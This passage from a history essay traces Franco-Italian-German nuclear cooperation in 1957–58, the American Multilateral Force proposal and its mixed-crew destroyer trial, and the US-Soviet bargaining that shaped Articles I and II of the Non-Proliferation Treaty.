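Many historians infer that F-I-G was mainly meant to extract concessions from Washington. Taviani later gave this view some support when he acknowledged that Amintore Fanfani, who became Italian prime minister in mid-1958, might have linked F-I-G to the Jupiters. But Moretti argues that Italy wanted European military cooperation for its own sake and saw an American counter-offer as a welcome extra. The order of events supports his argument at least partly. The three ministers agreed in January 1958 to suspend the nuclear work for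 a time, but in April, four months after the NATO summit, they took their largest step towards a bomb.

### The enrichment plant and de Gaulle's halt

On 8 April 1958 the ministers agreed to jointly finance an isotope separation plant in France. France's Euratom partners had declined to build such a plant the year before, but two of them, West Germany and Italy, were now prepared to pay for one that would also serve military purposes.

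Representatives of Italy's nuclear research committee agreed that Italy would contribute about 10 billion lire a year, roughly $16 million at the exchange rate of the time. In return, Italy would receive 60 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, enriched to 95 percent. The International Atomic Energy Agency later used 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as the approximate amount from which a bomb could be made, so Italy's share would have been enough for about two bombs.

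De Gaulle returned to office in early June. On 17 June he chaired a restricted council that suspended the nuclear cooperation, on the ground that a state should never share atomic weapons. Even so, in late July the French atomic energy commission still invited German defence officials to discuss the plant's technical and financial details. De Gaulle also told Quaroni that he favoured a European atomic bomb, although he may not have meant it.

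Italy withdrew from the plant for the time being that summer, either because it distrusted de Gaulle or because it lacked the money. The three countries probably closed their joint scientific research commission in December. Moretti concludes that de Gaulle at most finished off a project that was already failing. He points out that West Germany was also moving towards the American Starfighter, a jet it expected to be able to carry nuclear weapons. Strauss later wrote that it would have been "illogical" to put a French bomb on an American aircraft. German dependence on American equipment would have limited a joint arsenal even if de Gaulle had stayed out of power.

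### What survived

The armaments committee that the three ministers set up in January 1958 continued after the nuclear plan ended, and some of its commissions met until 1973. They worked mostly on conventional equipment. Italian representatives contributed to the design of the Transall transport aircraft, which is usually remembered as a Franco-German project.

The archive description of the Italian Ministry of Defense's *Ministry of Defense Memorandum to the Minister of Defense Andreotti* (1960), a set of progress reports from these groups, uses the phrase "co-owned nuclear weapons". The committee records that Moretti examined suggest more limited cooperation. In May 1960 a working group in Rome listed seven types of air-to-surface missile, four of them designed for nuclear warheads, but the three countries could agree on specifications for only one, a conventional missile. France later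 sought Italian money for a nuclear version of its AS-30 missile. The Italian air force declined in January 1963 because it wanted weapons that it was certain its Starfighters could carry. These talks concerned missiles that might carry warheads and did not revive the plan to make the warheads together.

### German money for Pierrelatte

France built its enrichment plant at Pierrelatte, in the Rhône valley, as a national project, but the cost soon renewed American fears of German involvement. In April 1963 the manager of the Deutsches Atomforum, the German nuclear industry association, told American diplomats that French visitors had asked for German money in December 1962. The figure mentioned in Washington was $250 million. President Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, ordered the CIA and the US Atomic Energy Commission to look for signs of Franco-German nuclear cooperation,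 according to the Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question*.

According to the Wilson Center's summary, the two agencies reported to Kennedy on 13 May that France had a plausible motive because it had underestimated the cost of Pierrelatte. A week later, the Atomic Energy Commission's *German Participation in Pierrelatte Gaseous Diffusion Plant* (1963) examined why West Germany might want a supply of enriched uranium independent of the United States, and warned that a Franco-German alliance could become "a European third force capable of dominating Western Europe".

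Hughes (1963), in *Franco-German Military Nuclear Cooperation*, reviewed the evidence for the State Department on 6 June and found no proof of joint weapons work or of any agreement to start it. German research officials confirmed that the French had raised the matter but said the sums were beyond their budget. The head of the French delegation denied making any request. According to Wells (1963), the German research minister, Hans Lenz, said that talks with France and Euratom about a reprocessing plant at Karlsruhe had probably started the rumours.

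Hughes still took the possibility seriously, because both governments could have defended a German payment as civilian. West Germany depended entirely on the United States for enriched reactor fuel and found the American conditions burdensome, so it could have said that it was buying a second source of supply. France could have said that Germany received only fuel, even though the money would have brought forward the supply of weapons-grade uranium for French bombs. West Germany could have sped up another country's weapons program without receiving warheads or breaking its own promise.

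### Partner, customer or entrant

In 1957 the US government already counted France among the likely nuclear states, and F-I-G would mainly have made the French program cheaper and faster. It would have had a larger effect on Italy, which had ruled out a national bomb, and West Germany, which had no weapons program. If Taviani's plan had succeeded, three countries would have had warheads by 1963 instead of one. A pool among states that lack a technology can create new programs because it brings together money and skills that no member would have assembled alone. F-I-G also involved no new renunciation of nuclear weapons, and it was arranged so that West Germany's existing renunciation would not obstruct it.

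West Germany and Italy might have become independent nuclear powers, depending on what France gave them. If France had supplied warheads that it made, maintained and could refuse to replace, both countries would have remained dependent on it. If Italy had received sixty kilograms of highly enriched uranium, France would have had less control, since Italy could have kept the uranium after a quarrel and tried to build weapons itself.

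There is a good case that France would never have let things go that far. Like the test sites, the enrichment plant was to be on French soil, and French scientists led the work. Badalassi and Gloriant describe a long-dominant view among historians that French governments consistently tried to stay strategically superior to West Germany. Consistent with this view, a French official in Bonn told the Americans in 1963 that joint atomic weapons research with Germany was against national policy. That year the French foreign minister also told his British counterpart that France would not support any arrangement that helped the Germans acquire a national nuclear capability. On this reading, West Germany would have paid for a French arsenal and had only a junior partner's say in it.

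Badalassi and Gloriant think this view exaggerates French ambitions to dominate, and point to repeated French efforts to take German interests into account. But most of their examples come from after 1958, when France had ruled out making nuclear weapons with Germany. For F-I-G itself, the promised delivery of weapons-grade uranium to Italy is better evidence that the Fourth Republic, which de Gaulle replaced, was prepared to share more than he was. The Fourth Republic had no tested bomb and too little money, so its partners could ask for a real share of the product. France no longer had to offer them a share once it was ready to pay for the program itself.

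## The Multilateral Force proposal, 1960–1965

By 1960 France had stopped offering its neighbours a share in its bomb. On 16 December 1960 Christian Herter, the outgoing US Secretary of State, proposed to NATO a nuclear fleet that the allies would own and run together, which became known as the Multilateral Force (MLF). Unlike the nuclear sharing arrangement of 1957, it would give allies part ownership of the missiles and warheads and a vote on firing them.

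*The Multilateral Force debates* (Kustnetsov, 2004) traces the idea of the Multilateral Force (MLF) to a report that Robert Bowie, a Harvard professor, wrote for the State Department. Herter offered five submarines with 80 Polaris missiles if the Europeans found a way to manage them. Kennedy endorsed the plan in May 1961 but saw no urgent military need for it. It gained momentum only in December 1962, when he met the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, at Nassau. Kennedy promised Britain Polaris missiles, and the two leaders called for a multilateral NATO force. The next month de Gaulle rejected the force, vetoed British entry into the Common Market and signed a friendship treaty with West Germany. Kennedy now also wanted the MLF to keep Bonn out of a nuclear partnership with Paris, and he sent a special ambassador, Livingston Merchant, to promote it in Europe.

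### The fleet and its rules

In December 1963, Italy's ambassador to NATO sent his foreign minister the American outline for the force. *Report from Alessandrini to Saragat concerning the Development of NATO MLF* (Alessandrini, 1963) described an initial fleet of 25 merchant-type surface ships carrying 200 Polaris A-3 missiles, eight per ship. Washington had dropped submarines because they cost too much, mixed crews would struggle in such cramped and demanding vessels, and Congress would probably object to foreigners aboard.

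Members would own and direct the force jointly, through a board with one governor from each country. No country could pay more than 40 percent of the cost or supply more than 40 percent of any ship's crew. The force therefore needed at least three members, since the United States and West Germany together could cover only 80 percent of the cost. Other allies were reluctant to pay the rest. Merchant found Britain willing to pay 10 percent, and British negotiators later tried to have crews, bases and services counted as payment. Greece and Turkey wanted the same concession.

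A member that left in the first fifteen years would lose its claim on the assets. If the force dissolved, each country would take back what it had supplied, so the warheads would return to the United States. Custody rules would protect the warhead designs, so members would learn to operate missiles at sea but not to build the warheads. The outline did not have members renounce national weapons, although a year later President Johnson wanted any agreement to include "strong undertakings" against spreading them.

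Firing the force's 200 missiles would have required the consent of every member. The outline also allowed a smaller group to decide, provided it included the United States, so Washington could have blocked a launch under either rule. West Germany could have blocked one under the unanimity rule, but only for these missiles. Kustnetsov estimates that the United States would still have held 95 percent of NATO's nuclear weapons, over which the board would have had no say.

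### The European clause

Jean Monnet and other advocates of European unity backed the MLF on condition that Washington offer to give up its veto once a genuinely European force became practicable. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*, written to Kennedy in June 1963, Bundy favoured making that offer but called it "a debating trick, for the present".

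In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 322* (1964), Johnson approved only a limited commitment. If the major nations of Europe achieved "full political unity", with a central authority able to decide on using nuclear weapons, the United States would accept that it was appropriate to reconsider the charter. Any revision would still need the approval of every member, so the United States kept a veto.

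Even this worried the British. The National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1964) records a White House meeting on 7 December 1964 at which Denis Healey, the British defence secretary, argued that the clause could mean the end of non-proliferation, because countries without nuclear weapons would one day gain control of some. Dean Rusk, the US Secretary of State, replied that he could not imagine a united Europe without France or Britain in it. If Rusk was right, a united Europe would have absorbed at least one existing nuclear state, and the number of nuclear powers need not have risen. But West Germany would have shared control of the weapons, which was what Healey feared.

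### The crew of the Claude V. Ricketts

The US Navy offered one of its guided-missile destroyers to show that sailors from different navies could run a modern warship together. *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Johnson* asked for approval of the test, which the White House gave on 20 January 1964. West Germany, Italy, Britain, Greece and Turkey had agreed to take part, and Belgium had declined. The Dutch cabinet decided in February to send 20 to 25 men, according to *Present at the Undoing*, a Wilson Center study of the cabinet's minutes. Taking part did not commit any country to joining the MLF.

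The Navy renamed the ship USS Claude V. Ricketts in June 1964, after an admiral who had explained the MLF to European governments and had recently died. The experiment ran for eighteen months, until the end of 1965. *Mixed Manning Demonstration Was a Success*, an article on The Big Nickel, a website about the ship, puts the American contingent at 10 officers and 164 sailors. That was about half the crew, more than the 40 percent allowed any one country on an MLF ship, and the six allies supplied the rest.

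Stars and Stripes (1964) reported that the Navy wanted to see how the men would work together despite differences in pay, customs, food and religion. The crew spoke English on duty and slept alongside the men they worked with, whatever their nationality. Each navy set its own men's pay, and they also received a supplement. The American captain handled discipline together with the senior officer from the offender's country. On a typical watch, an Italian officer was in charge of the bridge, with a Dutch deputy, a German at the helm and a British boatswain's mate.

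The ship returned to Norfolk, Virginia, in July 1965 after five months in the Mediterranean. Its captain, Thomas Fortson, told reporters he was more convinced than ever that mixed crews were "militarily feasible". Priest (2005), in *'In Common Cause'*, also judges the demonstration a considerable success but finds inherent long-term disadvantages in manning a ship this way.

The experiment answered one technical objection to the MLF. It could not show who should pay for the fleet or decide to use it, because the Ricketts was a US Navy ship under Washington's command. *Mixed-Manning “Feasible”* (1965), The Press' report of Fortson's remarks, added that the MLF had been shelved, at least for the time being.

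### Supporters and sceptics

In his June 1963 memorandum, Bundy wrote that the American officials in charge of the MLF were "passionate believers" in it. They included Merchant, Rostow and George Ball, the number two at the State Department. They saw it as a way to block national nuclear forces and de Gaulle, and had pressed for it on a tighter timetable than Kennedy would have chosen. Pentagon officials were more sceptical. Bundy admitted that the fleet was not militarily necessary. He noted that its European supporters were nearly all in foreign ministries rather than in the treasuries and defence ministries that would have to pay for it. He advised Kennedy to stop pressing the allies, but still thought it had been right to propose the force after Nassau, because otherwise de Gaulle would have had "a free field".

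Adenauer accepted the plan in April 1963, including the surface ships and the American veto. German negotiators had doubted the choice of ships and disliked the idea that other Europeans could veto the use of nuclear weapons on German territory. Ludwig Erhard, who became chancellor that October, was keener on the plan. He and his defence minister, Kai-Uwe von Hassel, wanted closer ties with Washington. Strauss, now out of office, openly opposed the MLF because he wanted a strong Europe built around France and West Germany.

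Britain's Conservative government worried about the cost and doubted there was a German threat to deal with. It also had little need to join because, according to the historian Matthew Jones, British negotiators had separated their purchase of Polaris missiles from the contentious parts of the Nassau agreement, including the MLF. Washington had therefore given up much of its leverage over the ally whose participation it most wanted.

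The Labour government that took office in October 1964 proposed an Atlantic Nuclear Force instead. As Alberque describes it, Britain would contribute its Polaris submarines and most of its V-bombers, its long-range nuclear aircraft. The United States would contribute at least as many submarines, non-nuclear allies would join a part of the force with mixed-nationality crews, and France could add forces if it wished. At the White House talks, the British offered four submarines and five or six bomber squadrons, which they said would supply a third of the force's power. Patrick Gordon Walker, the foreign secretary, argued that sharing control would make the Germans equal even if Britain's submarines kept British crews. Ball disagreed, saying that West Germany would still have a lesser status if Britain avoided the mixed crews that everyone else had joined.

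Many observers suspected that the British plan was meant to delay or kill the MLF. Strauss joked that the British fleet had torpedoed the MLF, although neither fleet existed.

The French government refused to join but was at first fairly tolerant, telling Bonn in 1963 that it would understand if West Germany joined. In late October 1964, when an agreement seemed near, it began to treat German membership as an unfriendly act. Prime Minister Georges Pompidou said cooperation under the Franco-German treaty would end if West Germany joined, and French officials threatened to leave NATO and disrupt the Common Market. France was already pressing Erhard to accept a common European grain price by 15 December, at the expense of German farmers. The two disputes soon merged into a single crisis in Franco-German relations.

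Italy's government approved of the plan in principle but did not commit itself on surface ships. Alessandrini urged his minister to support it, mainly because membership would give Italy a place among NATO's leading powers. He feared that the alternative was de Gaulle's idea of a directorate of three or four countries, which would probably exclude Italy. The Italians had hoped for a similar gain in status from the 1957 agreement with France and West Germany.

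The Dutch foreign ministry listed six advantages of joining, all political. The defence minister, Piet de Jong, called the force "inefficient, superfluous, and therefore undesirable" and wanted to spend the money on conventional weapons. Another minister, Marga Klompé, had objected in an early cabinet discussion that the scheme would simply give the Germans access to nuclear weapons. The Dutch joined the talks in December 1963 but never decided whether to join the fleet.

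### Why Johnson stopped pressing

In April 1964 Johnson told his officials to seek agreement by the end of the year without forcing the plan on the allies. By autumn it was hard to do both, because Britain wanted a different force and France was threatening reprisals. On 30 September Erhard suggested to Johnson that their two countries might go ahead alone if the others would not agree. Johnson warned him against it. A purely German-American force would have supported the Soviet charge that the plan was a way of arming West Germany, and it would have breached the 40 percent limit.

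In early December Johnson asked why Kennedy had been so cautious about the MLF. Bundy replied in a second *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)* that Kennedy had not thought the force worth having if only intense American pressure could secure it. Bundy still favoured pressing the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, but he set out the opposing case at length. He wrote that senior military officers were cool or hostile, and that he could not name one firm supporter in the Senate, which would have to ratify a treaty. The plan also dated from a period of heavy Soviet pressure on Berlin, which had since eased.

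Bundy told Johnson that going "full steam ahead" on the MLF risked a long political fight and a public defeat. At "half steam", the MLF would probably die, but Johnson would not bear all the blame. Bundy predicted that this would cause trouble with the Germans, but "nothing unmanageable".

Johnson decided not to force the MLF on allies who did not want it. His order of 17 December forbade American officials to press for a binding agreement or to suggest that Washington was in a hurry. He still thought an agreement would take Britain out of strategic deterrence, reducing the number of nuclear powers by one, and would make a "separate nuclear adventure" by the Germans much less likely. He then leaked the order to the press so that the MLF's supporters in his own government could not ignore it.

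Talks continued through 1965, partly because the administration thought they would help Erhard resist the Gaullists in Bonn. In April 1966 a White House order, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 345*, still asked the State and Defense Departments to consider one option with a NATO nuclear force and one without. By then NATO was moving towards consultation on nuclear planning, which did not require a new fleet.

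### Was there a German program to stop?

West Germany had no nuclear weapons program, and American estimates of the time did not forecast one soon, but Washington feared that Bonn might change its mind. In July 1964 Bundy told reporters that the MLF's main purpose was to bind the Germans in and prevent any independent force, according to notes published as the National Security Archive's *Background lunch with McGeorge Bundy*. He agreed that both Erhard's group and the opposition Social Democrats would probably prefer, deep down, to leave nuclear weapons in American hands, but said they needed the MLF as a "safety valve" in case Strauss and his wing eventually took a separate course.

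Yet Strauss opposed the MLF, so it could restrain him only indirectly, by helping his rivals show voters that loyalty to Washington brought West Germany a nuclear role. Von Hassel had something like this in mind when he told McNamara that the West German government was afraid of its own people, some of whom would push for more if the country had no part in the force.

The British government thought the offer was more likely to create German demand than to satisfy it, and German behaviour gives this view some support. In June 1963 Bundy saw no strong German wish for the MLF and thought Bonn supported it mainly to please the Americans. By December Alessandrini found the German delegate pushing harder than the American one. Nine months later Erhard was willing to go ahead with the United States alone. The change of chancellor explains part of this, since Erhard cared more than Adenauer about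 working with Washington. But the American campaign had also made the project matter more to Bonn. In December 1964 Ball argued that the German government's prestige now depended on the mixed crews. However, the growing demand was to join an American-led force, which falls well short of wanting a national bomb.

If the prospect of the MLF had been holding back a German nuclear weapons program, such a program should have become more likely after Johnson stopped pressing for the force. West Germany did not start one. This test is imperfect because the talks faded slowly and NATO soon offered Bonn a voice in nuclear planning, but it suggests that this much more limited form of participation was enough to forestall a German program.

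### Threats, troops and intentions

If the MLF did not restrain West Germany, American threats of abandonment may have. Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015), a study of West German policy from 1954 to 1969, argues that security guarantees are not always enough to restrain an ally and that a protector may also have to threaten to abandon it. The United States used such threats in the early 1960s to break up the alignment between Bonn and Paris. On this view, the MLF was at most an inducement offered alongside a more powerful threat.

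The political scientist Alexander Lanoszka, whose book covers West Germany, Japan and South Korea in detail, thinks coercion matters less than people assume in stopping allies from getting nuclear weapons. According to a notice from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, *Paul van Hooft contributes to H-Diplo roundtable on Alexander Lanoszka’s Atomic Assurance*, he argues that conventional forces stationed in an ally's region do most to reassure it. If the ally pursues a bomb anyway, he argues, its economic or technological dependence on its protector gives the protector more leverage than threats do. West Germany had both American troops on its soil and reactors that depended on American fuel.

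*Stuck Onshore* (2024) adds that West Germany was vulnerable to a preventive Soviet attack, so America's allies were wary of building up European strength to replace American troops. A German bomb program would have run the same risk, since the Soviet Union would have had the strongest reason to attack before the first weapon was ready.

Threats and reassurance are hard to separate because both depended on the American troops in Germany. Von Hassel raised the possibility of American isolationism with McNamara, and said the MLF would tie the United States to Europe for a long time. A government that already feared abandonment would take a threat seriously and also value a promise to stay. Bundy wrote to Johnson that the plan could safely fail, because the troops would remain in any case and the Germans would still need the United States.

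The sharper disagreement is over what West German leaders wanted. Gerzhoy's explanation requires that they wanted nuclear weapons enough that Washington had to stop them. Adenauer's remarks to his cabinet and Strauss's dealings with France are fair evidence of this for 1956 to 1958. The evidence is much weaker for Erhard's government. Its leading ministers wanted the United States to stay and West Germany to have the same standing as Britain, and they accepted an American veto to get both.

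### The problem of the veto

McNamara bluntly told von Hassel that the fleet would replace some American nuclear strength, so the Germans would be paying for something American taxpayers had financed until then, and that the United States would keep its veto. West Germany might have paid up to 40 percent of the cost for the power to block the use of 200 missiles, but not to order the launch of any.

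Washington had a strong reason not to offer more. McNamara told the British that the United States could not belong to a force in which it had no veto, because other countries must not be able to set off America's strategic forces. A few missiles fired from a jointly owned ship could have started a nuclear war in which American cities were targets.

Healey thought some Germans saw the MLF as a step towards a European force without an American veto, and he wanted Washington to rule that out. Ball declined because a permanent refusal would "play right into the hands of the Gaullists", who said that Europe could never be more than a junior partner in an American alliance. Gordon Walker answered that leaving the possibility open would only raise false hopes. A permanent veto would have left the allies paying a lot for very little control, but removing it would have given West Germany a share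 in an independent nuclear force, which the MLF's supporters in Washington had proposed the fleet largely to prevent.

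## Soviet opposition to nuclear sharing and the wording of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

American officials argued that the Multilateral Force would not increase the number of nuclear powers as long as Washington could veto any launch. The Soviet government expected the veto to disappear one day, and it refused to sign any treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons that would have allowed the force. The deadlock ended in late 1966, when the United States gave up joint ownership and the Soviet Union stopped insisting that a treaty restrict the rest of NATO's nuclear arrangements. Their compromise became Articles I and II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature on 1 July 1968.

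### A veto that Moscow did not trust

The negotiations started from an Irish resolution that the UN General Assembly approved unanimously in 1961. It called for an agreement under which nuclear states would keep control of their weapons and other states would not make or acquire any. According to the U.S. Department of State's official history, *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration* (2018), the two superpowers understood the resolution differently. The United States thought it allowed American warheads on allied soil and a jointly owned fleet. The Soviet Union wanted to stop West Germany from gaining "access" to nuclear weapons in any form.

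In April 1963 the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, predicted that West Germany's first step in such a fleet would be to replace unanimity with majority voting "and thus eliminate the US veto", as quoted by Alberque. The prediction had some basis, since American officials were discussing whether a united Europe might one day run the force without the United States.

Some of Moscow's allies were even more hostile. In October 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told them he could accept NATO's nuclear arrangements if a treaty constrained West Germany. Władysław Gomułka, the Polish leader, demanded an explicit ban on multilateral forces, and East Germany asked Moscow to at least keep opposing them in public. After Khrushchev lost power a year later, the Warsaw Pact governments pressed his successors to take a harder line. In December 1964 the foreign minister, Andrei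 Gromyko, told Dean Rusk that the Soviet Union would regard the force "in whatever form" as a hostile act.

West Germany set the opposite condition. Its foreign minister, Gerhard Schröder, said the country could promise not to acquire nuclear weapons only once the force existed. In April 1965 William Foster, head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, warned his colleagues that they might end up with neither a fleet nor a treaty. He argued that they were defending a project that might never happen while other countries moved closer to a bomb.

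### The rival drafts of 1965

Britain's draft treaty banned transferring control of nuclear weapons to "any association of States". American officials thought this too strict, because it would stop a politically united Europe from running a nuclear force by majority vote. They proposed to ban transfers into the "national control" of a non-nuclear state, along with any act that raised the total number of states and organisations able to use nuclear weapons independently. Under that formula Britain could have merged its arsenal into a European force, because the force would have replaced Britain as a nuclear power and left the total unchanged. The American ambassador in London warned that the two governments were on a "collision course".

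Foster presented the American draft on 17 August 1965 to the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, the main negotiating forum. The British delegate, Lord Chalfont, said publicly that he would rather close the European option.

The Soviet draft of 24 September went much further. It would have denied non-nuclear states any right to participate in the "ownership, control or use" of nuclear weapons. It would also have barred nuclear powers from giving allied troops the weapons, or control over their placement or use, even if those troops were under an alliance's command. Spurgeon Keeny of the US National Security Council staff thought this would outlaw NATO's existing arrangements. He also guessed that Moscow might give up the wording if Washington gave up the fleet, which is roughly what happened a year later.

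On 19 November the General Assembly adopted Resolution 2028 by 93 votes to none, with five abstentions. Its sponsors, the committee's eight non-aligned members, wanted a treaty that balanced the obligations of nuclear and non-nuclear states and had no "loop-holes" that would let any state spread nuclear weapons directly or indirectly. Both superpowers voted for the resolution and then cited it in support of their own positions. Rusk cited the loophole phrase to Dobrynin when urging quick agreement on a text, and in January 1966 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, cited it to President Johnson when arguing that NATO's plans should be abandoned.

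### Why the negotiators dropped "access"

Johnson wrote back to Kosygin that proliferation occurs when a non-nuclear country acquires its own national capability, or can fire nuclear weapons without the "explicit concurrent decision" of an existing nuclear power. He would not sign anything that barred allies from taking part in their own defence in other ways. In March the United States put a similar definition of control into its draft treaty. It also closed a gap in the earlier text, which would have let a nuclear power hand its whole arsenal to a new group of non-nuclear states, because the total number of states or groups controlling nuclear weapons would not have risen.

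In June a Soviet diplomat, J. M. Vorontsov, said privately that Moscow was worried about West German "physical access" to the weapons and did not intend to change existing arrangements. Rusk drafted a short treaty around that phrase. Adrian Fisher, Foster's deputy, then pointed out that allied troops already transported American warheads and attached them to their own aircraft and missiles. The warheads had electromechanical locks and stayed in American custody, but it would be hard to argue that the troops had no physical access to them. Foster had just told the Geneva committee that allies could do none of these things, which the U.S. State Department history describes as "not accurate".

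Washington dropped Rusk's draft. At the end of July Fisher offered the Soviet delegate, Alexei Roshchin, a simpler ban on the "transfer" of nuclear weapons to non-nuclear states. The term suited the Americans because their atomic energy law already prohibited such transfers and, in their view, nuclear sharing did not involve one. Roshchin replied that the text also had to cover alliances.

### New York, September 1966

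Johnson had told Rusk to ask whether Moscow would sign the treaty if Washington guaranteed never to give up its veto. On 22 September Gromyko, in New York for the General Assembly, said the veto was irrelevant and asked whether plans for a multilateral force still existed. *The Issue of Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1966), the Soviet account in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, records Rusk saying that he did not know himself. It also records that he then asked to go off the record and said that NATO and the United States had their own reasons for never letting West Germany fire nuclear weapons. The American memorandum, published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States*, contains neither remark.

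Two days later, much of the dispute was about a preposition. The Americans had offered to ban transfers "through" alliances to a non-nuclear state. Roshchin wanted to ban transfers "to" alliances, because NATO could own a fleet collectively without any non-nuclear member gaining national control. Foster resisted, saying that this would rub salt in the wound after everything Washington had told Bonn about the force. Leonard Meeker, the State Department's legal adviser, suggested not naming the recipients, and the negotiators added "to any recipient whatsoever" to their list of options. Gromyko first objected that this seemed to forbid a country to transfer weapons to itself. According to the American record, in the same State Department series, he used three teacups to explain what he meant by access through an alliance.

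Rusk later described the argument to Harlan Cleveland, the American ambassador to NATO. Cleveland's *Notes on Washington Trip* (1966) records that Gromyko counted the alliance as a sixteenth entity alongside its fifteen members. Rusk thought this meaningless, because he could not imagine giving weapons to the alliance without giving them to its members. Cleveland thought the distinction had some meaning. He said the United States could in theory hand warheads to NATO's supreme commander, so the important thing was whether it gave up control of them. Rusk also told Cleveland that joint ownership of warheads "is out".

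Gromyko made concessions too. He said the treaty should state only what it prohibited, and that he was not asking for a ban on consultation. By 30 September his negotiators had dropped their wording on participation, access, placement on allied territory and training. Both sides accepted that the treaty would not apply in a general war, when, in Rusk's words, "all bets are off". In Washington that week, Chancellor Erhard told Johnson that nobody expected a "hardware solution" (shared ownership of weapons) any longer, so long as Germans knew what say they would have in nuclear strategy. By December the two superpowers had agreed on the text of both articles.

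### What Articles I and II forbid

Article I binds the nuclear-weapon states, and Article II binds the non-nuclear-weapon states. The official text, UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, combines parts of the US and Soviet drafts.

| Term | American drafts, 1965–66 | Soviet draft, 1965 | Final treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "transfer" | no weapons into a non-nuclear state's national control | no weapons, and no control over them or their placement or use | no weapons or other nuclear explosives, and no control over them |
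| "control" | ability to fire without a nuclear state's decision | even a share in ownership, control or use is forbidden | no definition |
| "directly, or indirectly" | covers transfer through a military alliance | covers groups of states, and allied troops under alliance command | covers "any recipient whatsoever" |

The ban on transferring weapons covers transfers of ownership, even if the recipient cannot fire the weapons. The Multilateral Force that Washington outlined in 1963, with jointly owned warheads, would therefore have broken both articles despite the American veto. Rusk told Johnson that a multilateral force would still be possible if it did not own the warheads. For example, the allies could have shared the ships and missiles while the United States kept the warheads.

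Article II goes much further than West Germany's 1954 promise not to make nuclear weapons on its own soil. A non-nuclear member may not make nuclear weapons anywhere, acquire them in any other way, or seek or receive help in making them. West Germany could therefore no longer have warheads made for it in France. But France did not join the treaty until 1992, so Article I did not bind the one neighbour that had considered such a project. Neither article prevents a member from building civilian enrichment or reprocessing plants.

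The United States explained how it read the treaty in four answers to its allies' questions, which Alberque reprints. The treaty did not prohibit the transfer of aircraft and missiles without warheads, and it did not deal with consultation and planning. American weapons could remain on allied territory under American control until a decision to go to war, at which point the treaty would "no longer be controlling". A new federated European state could succeed to the nuclear status of one of its members, but only if it controlled its own defence and all foreign policy related to its external security. A looser partnership, such as a joint Franco-German force, would not qualify.

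Foster handed these answers to Roshchin on 28 April 1967. Roshchin took them without comment, and Soviet speeches on the treaty in Geneva stopped mentioning NATO. American officials had hoped for this response. Rusk had feared that an open contradiction would give opponents in West Germany and Italy a pretext to reject the treaty.

### Consultation in place of ownership

Erhard got the voice he wanted through a plan of Robert McNamara's. In mid-1965 the US defence secretary proposed that a small group of NATO defence ministers discuss how to consult on nuclear weapons. Ten ministers formed the Special Committee, which first met that November and split its work among three groups. The group on nuclear planning consisted of the United States, Britain, West Germany, Italy and Turkey. It met in Washington in February 1966 to discuss the Soviet threat, NATO's forces and plans, and how a nuclear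 war might turn out.

Moscow at first attacked this arrangement too. Gromyko said in December 1965 that it would "camouflage" West German access to nuclear weapons. A year later NATO made the arrangement permanent. Any member could join the new Nuclear Defense Affairs Committee, while a smaller Nuclear Planning Group did the detailed work. West Germany was among the countries with permanent seats on the group, which first met in April 1967.

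Its members learned about American weapons and plans and could influence them, but they owned no warheads and could not order a launch. This was in some ways a better deal for West Germany than the fleet, because the country could discuss NATO's nuclear plans more broadly without paying for up to 40 percent of a new force. Italy also got a place among the leading allies, which its diplomats had wanted from both earlier projects.

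Consultation worked partly because German demand for hardware was already shrinking. In *INR Thomas L Hughes to the Secretary*, an American intelligence analysis, Hughes attributed German leaders' declining interest in hardware partly to the Special Committee. He also cited the suspension of the fleet talks, the crisis over France's withdrawal from NATO's military command and a reduced fear of war in Europe. The Germans had also learned from the earlier campaign that most of their allies would not support them.

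### German and Italian resistance

In 1965 West German officials told the British that nuclear sharing should come before a non-proliferation treaty, and that Bonn should get Soviet concessions on German reunification in return for signing. They also wanted the treaty to allow for a future European federation that could decide on nuclear use by majority vote. As late as July 1966 the defence minister, Kai-Uwe von Hassel, still preferred a jointly owned nuclear force.

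In 1965 Italy's foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, suggested a weaker commitment in case the treaty talks stalled. Non-nuclear states would forgo nuclear weapons for a fixed period and then regain their freedom of action. The following year Italian diplomats proposed a period of three years. They said Italy itself did not want to share nuclear hardware, but that a temporary ban might suit the Germans. Washington discouraged the idea while a permanent treaty still seemed possible.

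After the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on the first two articles, West Germany wanted to know exactly what the Soviets had accepted. Its ambassador, Heinrich Knappstein, began raising questions with Foster and his colleagues at a meeting on 13 January 1967, recorded in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Draft Articles of Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1967). West Germany eventually received answers to twelve questions, which the United States condensed into the four it later gave to Roshchin.

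Inspection took longer to settle. The treaty was to require non-nuclear members to accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but five of the six Euratom countries were non-nuclear and wanted to keep their existing Euratom inspections. Moscow objected to Western allies inspecting one another. The superpowers could not resolve this in time for their joint draft of August 1967, so they left Article III blank. Germany, Italy and Japan raised objections that autumn, Euratom put forward five principles on 24 October, and the United States made a new proposal on 2 November (U.S. Department of State, 2018).

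Under the compromise in the January 1968 draft, non-nuclear parties would have to conclude safeguards agreements with the IAEA, but could do so "either individually or together with other States". Euratom could therefore negotiate for its members and keep its inspectors, with the IAEA verifying their work.

West Germany signed the treaty on 28 November 1969, a few weeks after Willy Brandt became chancellor, but said it would not ratify until Euratom and the IAEA had reached an agreement, which they signed in April 1973. West Germany and Italy ratified on 2 May 1975, more than seven years after the compromise on inspection. Even then the renunciation could be reversed, because the treaty had an initial term of 25 years and any member could leave on three months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests.

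### The later dispute over nuclear sharing

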